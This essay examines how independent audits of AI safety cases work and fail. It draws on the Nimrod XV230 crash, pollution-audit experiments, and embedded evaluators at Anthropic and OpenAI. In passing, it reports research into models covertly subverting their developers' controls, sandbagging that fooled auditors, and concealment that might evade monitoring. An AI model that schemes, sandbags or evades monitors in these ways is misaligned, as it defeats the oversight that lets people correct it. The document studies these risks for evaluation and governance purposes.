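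The other review drew on far more evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw internal test scores, staff surveys and figures on computing power, and interviewed about 15 people. In August, Anthropic had stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

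The research behind that review supports one of METR's objections from May, that ruling out full automation would not rule out acceleration from AI that assists people. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length, METR learned that AI contributed mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous work playing a smaller part.

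Readers have to take much of the estimate on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Their agreement let METR disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Some of its most important findings did. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. The same article reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure on its own models, found only a small increase in the rate of progress. This does not contradict METR, since the two companies may differ, but outsiders cannot compare the results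 properly while so much of METR's evidence is secret.

The two reviews covered misalignment and automated research, but not the report's claims about biological and chemical weapons. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic promises in its safety policy only to "work towards" comprehensive public review of its risk reports. The policy calls for a new report every three to six months, so the successor to the August report is due by February 2027.

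## Independence, access and audits that failed

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic showed it the material, answered its questions and let it publish. Anthropic could have refused at any point. Even a reviewer with excellent methods can produce a worthless verdict if the company controls what the reviewer sees and says, or if nobody makes sure the reviewer does the work.

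### What an auditor needs

An auditor has to be free to give an unwelcome verdict. Suppose the retailer hires an auditor for its refund agent and mentions that it will soon need audits of five more systems. Audits involve many close judgements, such as whether overpayments count as errors, and even an honest auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to settle each one in the retailer's favour.

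Auditors also need competence, which can conflict with independence because people learn how the most capable models go wrong mainly by working with the companies that build them. They need access to the evidence and the staff who produced it, and a way to get their findings acted on. The assessor in British defence has no veto, so the assessor's opinion matters only if it reaches someone who can act. An auditor can publish a finding or escalate it past the people it criticises to a board or a regulator.

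Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise, independence, access and the freedom to publish as the things evaluators need, but does not include a right to escalate.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, took off for a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor 11 minutes after refuelling from a tanker aircraft. They turned towards Kandahar and sent a mayday call, but their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. The pilot of a Harrier flying above them then reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

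Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe, most probably after overflowing during the refuelling. The fire broke out in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. Engineers had created the danger in three steps, by fitting the pipe in about 1969, adding a duct for a cooling system in about 1979, and making the refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989.

The government appointed the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to examine why nobody had caught the problem, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), three years after the crash. Regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002, and the Nimrod had one, which cost £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company that had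 once been part of the ministry, was the independent adviser.

The safety case listed the hazard that destroyed XV230, a fire starting at the hot pipe, as H73, but nobody had properly assessed it. According to Haddon-Cave's summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. He found that the company gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

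The project team gave a fairly junior person the job of managing the safety case and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. It signed off the work and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and then signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the reports. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

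Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Nobody can prove this, but his argument is stronger because the safety case already listed the risk as hazard H73, and the team preparing it only needed to finish the analysis.

### How three organisations missed it

Everyone involved tended to assume that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the refuelling equipment had been permanently fitted for only about half of that time, the RAF had begun flying the aircraft much harder in the late 1990s, and the airframes were ageing. Nimrods had also leaked fuel, and Haddon-Cave thought the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

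Three organisations handled the safety case, which should have given three chances to notice the gap, but Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team had "outsourced its thinking". If each organisation had a 20% chance of missing the gap and they worked independently, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third trust the first, the chance stays at 20%. Extra signatures can even raise it, because each party has a reason to check less carefully when it sees the others.

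QinetiQ could have discovered the problem with very little effort. Because 40% of the hazards were open, an adviser who looked up six at random would have found at least one open hazard about 95% of the time. That would have shown that the work was unfinished, though not that H73 was the fatal hazard.

QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE Systems, which wrote the safety case. But QinetiQ never clarified its role, and *'Lamentable' failures led to Nimrod crash that killed 14* (Sengupta, 2009) reports Haddon-Cave's view that it had failed to act as the ministry's independent "conscience". The project team that QinetiQ advised wanted the task finished, and senior officials had ordered a 20% cut in costs across the defence logistics organisation. QinetiQ's independence from BAE Systems therefore gave little protection, because its customer also wanted quick approval.

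Accounting rules would have made this harder because they require an auditor who gives limited assurance to summarise the work behind the conclusion. QinetiQ would have had to write that it had attended a meeting and read nothing, or lie.

### The "risk case"

Haddon-Cave also found that many military safety cases were long, obscure and written by consultants who had never seen the aircraft. Their writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and set out to argue that the equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

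He proposed renaming the documents "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. The ministry would write them in-house, with a major role for front-line staff, and keep them short and easy to understand. He drew partly on John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, who thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed.

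The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to the December 2009 statement *Nimrod Review*. It rejected his new name for safety cases because it thought the change would cause confusion, but promised to achieve the same effect without it. Most of the substance of his recommendations was kept, and the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records the ministry's answers in detail. The regulations adopted a version of his definition, in which a safety case is "reasonable confirmation" that people are managing the risks to as low as is reasonably practicable.

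Charles Haddon-Cave's proposal in the Nimrod Review to rename safety cases "risk cases" probably mattered less than he hoped. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, and METR still found that one of them used a flawed survey to support a claim of very low risk. His definition, which asks for "confirmation" that risks are managed, may also encourage the habit he wanted to break, of assuming a system is safe and then looking for evidence that it is.

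Haddon-Cave wanted a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, to own each risk case. The government instead gave ownership to the senior officers responsible for operating the aircraft and had the regulator audit the cases. This seems better, because a regulator that owned a case would be auditing its own work. The government also declined to create a single professional body to accredit safety experts and set their ethical standards, preferring to work with existing engineering institutions.

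The reforms gave engineers in airworthiness posts the right to escalate directly to the regulator, bypassing their chain of command. In 2012 the panel found that this line of communication was working. It also found that the regulator had never been fully staffed, and it did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter. A later manual, the MAA's *MASSC*, includes guidance for authors on the Nimrod's pitfalls.

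### When an audit becomes a ritual

Similar failures had occurred on British railways. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave recalled what Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. Holden said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

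The accounting scholar Michael Power developed the general criticism in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that auditors rarely have the time or knowledge to inspect an organisation's real work, so they inspect its systems for controlling that work, and the organisation learns to produce records that satisfy them. The audit then reassures the public whether or not the work is good. When something goes wrong, people usually demand more audits.

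In AI, critics call it safety-washing when a developer deliberately uses the appearance of outside scrutiny to look safer than it is. An evaluator can contribute to this without meaning to. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, because people had begun to treat METR as something like an official watchdog.

The likelihood ratio can distinguish an audit from a ritual. Here it is the probability of a sign-off if the system is safe, divided by the probability if it is unsafe. QinetiQ was about as likely to sign off an unsafe aircraft as a safe one, so the ratio was about 1 and its signature should not have changed anyone's opinion of the Nimrod. Before relying on an audit, a reader can ask what the auditor would have found and written if the system had been unsafe.

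Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly, but warned that they can become a comfort blanket. Power's argument is easier to illustrate than to test. Better evidence comes from fields where researchers could compare auditors' reports with the facts.

### Who pays, who chooses and who checks the auditor

The best test of auditor independence was in Gujarat, an Indian state where factories had to commission yearly pollution audits and could choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers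 also paid these auditors for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when about 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was real, about 52 of every 93 plants with clean reports, or 56%, were breaking the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

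The researchers made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands, provides some evidence on separate factors. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory rather than the buyer paid for the audit, when an auditor had visited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. These are correlations, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways.

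Both studies concern violations that a second inspector can check for, for instance by putting another probe in a chimney. Nobody can yet measure whether a model is hiding an ability, so back-checks on AI auditors would have to work differently, perhaps by planting known flaws in a safety case. The sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues was in effect a back-check, and it exposed a competence problem that better pay would not fix.

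### Inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes this as the top of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

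METR may publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto its reports. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. This right matters because Anthropic had already redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its review of automated research.

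Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices also face limits on access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team does not normally see the models' architecture, because Anthropic fears leaks from evaluators who also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR's other researchers who collaborate with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects secrets but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the team's conclusions.

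According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. This funding model avoids the clearest conflict of interest in the Gujarat experiment. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, it has accepted computing credits from developers in the past, and it still depends on them for access.

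Anthropic pays its other main evaluator, Faculty, which is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Faculty would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, an arrangement close to the central fund in Gujarat. Anthropic deserves some credit for saying so, but it has already begun paying its evaluator, and no such fund exists.

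Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners are there by law. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and the main thing it can do with an unwelcome finding is publish it.

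Evaluators' right to publish was still in dispute shortly before the announcement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. Readers of an evaluator's report therefore need to know which terms applied.

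### Inside OpenAI

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
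- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

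These claims look like one layer of a safety case, so Apollo's task is closer to judging a safety argument than to checking conformance. Even if all four were true, concluding that "this model is safe to use inside OpenAI" would need a separate argument. For example, the unspoken habits of concealment that METR warned about in its review of Claude Opus 4 might not show up in a model's written reasoning.

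OpenAI describes the assessments as "complementing our safety cases". None of the four assessors' announced roles includes judging a complete safety case. Each specialist looks at a part, so there is some risk of repeating the mistake made with the Nimrod safety case, where each party believed another was looking at the whole.

Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which makes it hard to report a concern discreetly. If 5 of 100 relevant employees knew of a serious problem and Apollo interviewed 20 of the 100 at random, it would have about a 68% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company chose the 20 and left those five out, even innocently, the chance would be zero.

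Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo itself for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

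Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticises the assessors' narrow scopes and their lack of access to the company's internal chat system. She says outsiders find their blind spots through interviews. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

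The criticism is fair given what was promised, but the terms are a large improvement on earlier practice. Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's scheming safety case without seeing any internal data, whereas Apollo will see training data, flagged incidents and unreleased models.

### What the pledges and laws require

METR and Apollo will form their own judgements because their agreements allow it. Public commitments tend to provide for something narrower or leave this unspecified.

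Six companies signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026. Anthropic describes its pledge as partnering with "independent external auditors or evaluators", while OpenAI describes independent assessments of its safety controls. Testing whether controls work is useful in an audit, but it does not show that the company has the right ones. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies must hire outside auditors by the end of the month, although minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they have criteria, as accounting firms did under the EU's Digital Services Act.

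From 2028, Illinois law requires large developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year. Laws of this kind, such as California's, require developers to publish a safety framework, which gives auditors something definite to check. The most natural audit under such a law is a conformance audit, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. Still, a mandatory yearly audit would expose a company that ignores its own promises.

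The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers to explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would stop holding, which is close to a safety case. Developers must also have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a genuine search finds no suitable evaluator. The evaluators supply test results, and the regulator judges the argument.

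The code also requires each company to assess both whether its framework is adequate and whether staff adhere to it.

| Arrangement | Status | What outsiders do | Conformance or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | Assess risks, incidents and practices | Mainly judgement |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Agreement with the company, details unsettled | Test models and safeguards | Both possible |
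| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreements with the company | Test selected claims and monitoring | Judgement on parts of the argument |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Assess safety controls | Not settled, closer to conformance |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Legal duty | Audit every year | Probably conformance |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, tied to the AI Act | Test the riskiest models | Outsiders test, the AI Office judges |

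The arrangements that bind companies most firmly seem to rely least on the auditor's judgement. This is partly unavoidable, because a court can decide whether a company followed its framework but would struggle to decide whether a safety argument is persuasive when experts have not agreed on what "safe enough" means. Regulators could still require an independent opinion on the safety argument without prescribing the verdict, just as New York requires a bias audit but does not require the tool to pass. Such a law would also have to specify who chooses the auditor, a choice that all the company agreements in the table leave to the developer.

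### Internal audit

Companies can also employ internal auditors, who report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that these auditors could spot weak risk management, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive concerns from whistleblowers. The EU code asks its signatories to assign this kind of responsibility. The Central Electricity Generating Board's health and safety department did similar work, and its scrutiny of the operating side influenced the British defence standard.

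Internal auditors have two advantages that an outside reviewer would find hard to match. They can see almost everything without negotiating a contract, including the trade secrets that Anthropic keeps from METR, and they are there when decisions are made. In the refund case, an internal auditor could notice in March that engineers were about to raise the £100 cap, while an outside auditor who visits every October would find out seven months later.

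The weakness of internal auditors is that the company pays their salaries and controls their careers. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture an internal audit team, that it slows work down, and that it is limited by its staff's ability to recognise bad practice. Its reports usually stay private, so they do little for anyone outside the company. Outside auditors should probably treat its findings as a starting point for their own checks, not a substitute for them, as nuclear inspectors do with the findings of an operator's own reviewers.

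## What a partial verdict can and cannot establish

In most audits of AI safety cases, reviewers judge whether the safety argument is credible without establishing that the system is safe, so someone still has to decide whether to release it. How much the verdict should affect that decision depends on how often such audits miss serious flaws and what would happen if this one did.

### What a pass is worth

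Suppose that 30% of the safety cases auditors receive have a serious flaw, and that audits catch 60% of the flawed cases and wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 safety cases, 300 are flawed and 700 are sound. Auditors pass 120 of the flawed cases and 630 of the sound ones, so the share of passed cases with a serious flaw is:

120 ÷ (120 + 630) = 16%

A pass therefore cuts the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to 16%, by Bayes' rule. The improvement depends mostly on how many flawed cases audits catch:

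| Flawed cases that audits catch | Chance that a passed case is flawed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 16% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

An audit that catches only 10% of flawed cases rejects them no more often than sound ones, so a pass gives the reader no information. QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case gave readers about as little. A pass is also less reassuring when more cases are flawed to begin with. If 60% of cases were flawed, as might be true of a new kind of system, a pass from the original audit would still leave a 40% chance of a flaw.

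Nobody has measured how often audits catch flawed safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, and the most relevant review they found relied on literature and interviews. A reader who takes a pass to mean only a 5% chance of a flaw is assuming that audits catch nine in ten flawed cases. The small studies of reviewers do not support that assumption. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, for example, auditors misclassified most of the models.

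A second audit with the same rates would cut the chance of a flaw from 16% to about 8%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first audit's. If both teams use the same checklist and lack the same knowledge, they will pass the same 120 flawed cases, and the chance will stay at 16%.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A chance of error in the argument has a surprisingly large effect on claims of very low risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe when scientists calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the scientists' argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full chance is:

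P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument is then one in a million, about 1,000 times the scientists' figure, so nearly all of the overall risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals give. They also examine the safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, in which physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of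 error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

The argument did contain an error. It relied on the survival of planets and stars despite natural collisions, but observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the conclusion held even though the original argument had failed.

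One objection is that doubt about an argument could also mean that the risk is lower than calculated. It could, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as risky. A more practical difficulty is that the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is usually a guess, though the formula still shows which guesses matter.

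Suppose the retailer calculates that its refund agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly paying out more than £10,000 in any month. The safety case passes the audit, which leaves a 16% chance of a serious flaw. The auditor guesses that an agent with a flawed safety case would break the limit in one month out of 20. The chance of breaking the limit in any month is then:

0.84 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.0088

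That is almost nine times the retailer's figure. If the retailer refined its calculation until it showed one in a million, the chance would fall only from 0.88% to 0.8%. An audit that caught 90% of flawed cases would lower it to about 0.3%. A daily check by a clerk that stopped nine in ten of the bad months caused by a flaw would lower it to about 0.16%, and would make the system safer even if the retailer's argument were wrong.

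### The conservative bound

Safety engineers have a way to calculate with doubt when they know almost nothing about what happens if a claim is false. It comes from Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. Suppose an expert is willing to state only one thing, a confidence of 1 − *x* that a system fails at a rate of at most *y* each time someone calls on it. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this is that the failure rate is exactly *y* if the claim is true, and that the system always fails if the claim is false. The chance that it fails the next time is then at most:

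y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

An expert who is 95% confident in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can therefore safely claim only about 1 in 20. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000. The claimed rate can never be lower than the expert's doubt, *x*, so 95% confidence in even a one-in-a-billion rate would still support a claim of only about 1 in 20.

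This is the formula from Ord and colleagues, with failure assumed to be certain whenever the argument is wrong. Bishop and colleagues admit that the result is too pessimistic to be of much practical use by itself. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) replaces certain failure with the worst failure rate that the assessor thinks possible. In its example, an assessor is 99% confident that a system has at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure each time it operates, and certain that the chance is no worse than 1 in 1,000. Together, these beliefs support a claim of only about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse than one in a billion.

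The next table applies both versions to a claim that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses.

| Confidence in the claim | Supported claim if the system might always fail | Supported claim if it fails at most once in 100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 920 |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 99% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 99.91% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,200 |

The right-hand column is much better, but someone has to justify the limit of once in 100 uses with an argument that does not depend on the original safety case. For the refund agent, the £100 cap and the ceiling of 5,000 refunds do this by limiting the worst month to £500,000, however often the agent errs. Developers of the most capable AI models have a harder time finding such a limit, because part of the concern is that a model might get around the safeguards.

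### What a clean record adds

A record of safe operation makes the conservative bound less severe. In one example, an expert starts with 99% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, which supports a claim of only about 1 in 95. After 50 uses without a failure, the expert can claim about 1 in 1,700. Fifty successes are weak evidence that a system is very reliable, but they rule out the possibility that it nearly always fails, which accounted for most of the bound.

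However long the record, it cannot support a failure rate lower than the expert's original 1 in 2,000 unless the expert says more at the start. The expert could state some confidence, however small, in an even lower failure rate, but experts are poor at judging such small probabilities. The expert could also assign some probability to the system having no faults at all. That can be reasonable for a small program that engineers have checked mathematically, but it would be hard to defend for a language model.

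Stronger claims take longer to support. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor with 80% confidence in an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 uses without an accident before claiming even a rate of 1 in 10,000. People who use the system during those first 1,000 uses face the greatest uncertainty, which is one reason to deploy a new system in small numbers and watch it closely.

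A clean record helps only if past uses resemble future ones and someone would have noticed a failure. Months of public use could support METR's May 2026 verdict on automated research because users would probably have noticed a model that could do a researcher's job.

### Putting a number on confidence

All these calculations need a figure for confidence, and safety engineers disagree about whether anyone can produce a reliable one. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. In most of them, an assessor judges each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the judgements into a confidence level for the top claim.

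Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, tried to reproduce each method's published example and then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods. In one, they cut the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90% to 86%. Of the other three methods, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that did not suit the test.

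Many of the methods could also hide a serious gap. Suppose a safety case covers 20 hazards, and the assessor has 95% confidence in the protection against 19 of them and 5% in the protection against the other. The average is 90.5%, even though one hazard is almost certainly out of control. The result could also depend on how the author divided the argument. Two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%.

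Only two of the methods came with any test on people, one an experiment with 31 master's students and the other a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about the method. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that these failures come mostly from doing arithmetic on unsound arguments. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first look for defeaters and decide whether the argument is sound, and calculate confidence only if it is. They would therefore reject the case with the uncontrolled hazard before calculating an average. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the example of splitting a claim contrived, because confidence in each small part would normally be lower than in the whole.

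The reply works better for the extreme examples than for moderate ones. Reviewers would reject a claim at 5%, but they might disagree about one at 75%. If they accept it, an average over 20 claims would hide its weakness almost as much as before.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of formula. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, three claims have confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%, and the combined confidence ranges from 55% to 99.7% depending on how the claims support the conclusion. The refund argument needs all three of its claims, so with these figures, confidence that it holds could be at most 80%, the figure for its weakest claim, and as low as 55% if the three doubts never overlapped. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend such formulas for general use, but stopped because the top claim always ended up with very low confidence.

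Researchers have tried this approach on an AI safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by a team that included Stephen Barrett, who later led the review of DeepMind's scheming safety case, applies Assurance 2.0 to the claim that deploying a model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Part of the argument is that the developer would take a dangerous function out of service within a week. This requires three things to happen in sequence, and the team estimated its confidence in each:

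- Monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day (48%).
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection (81%).
- The developer takes the system offline within a day of the top claim becoming false (56%).

Averaging the estimates would give 62%, which is misleading because the plan fails if any step fails. Bloomfield and Rushby reanalysed the example and concluded that multiplying is correct here, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The product is about 22%.

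The 22% is only as reliable as the three estimates, but it helps in comparing improvements. Raising confidence in detection to 90% would lift the result to 41%, whereas raising confidence in the update to 90% would lift it only to 24%. The developer should therefore work on detection first, and that conclusion would hold even if the estimates were fairly far off. Errors that large would undermine a rule allowing the developer to release the model once the result reaches some threshold.

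Verbal and numerical estimates can both mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, a misunderstanding that a number could have prevented. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had serious worries about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

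Auditors can also explain their confidence in words. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose that authors write a separate confidence argument alongside the safety argument. This second argument gives reasons to believe each step of the first, lists the remaining uncertainties, and explains why they are small enough to accept. Readers can dispute a written reason more easily than a figure of 85%, but they still have to judge what "small enough" means.

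### When a second argument helps

A second argument for the same claim can greatly reduce doubt. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing leaves a 5% doubt about whether a program contains unreachable code, and analyzing the code without running it leaves a 10% doubt. If the doubts are independent, the combined doubt falls to 0.5%. But if everything that could defeat the testing would also defeat the analysis, the doubt stays at 5%.

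In practice, people are rarely sure that two arguments are independent. If reviewers are only 90% confident of independence, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply this by the 99.5% confidence that full independence would give and get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too harsh, since the stronger argument still counts even if the two overlap. If the arguments are either fully independent or completely overlapping, confidence would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Their main point still holds, because doubt about independence takes away much of the gain.

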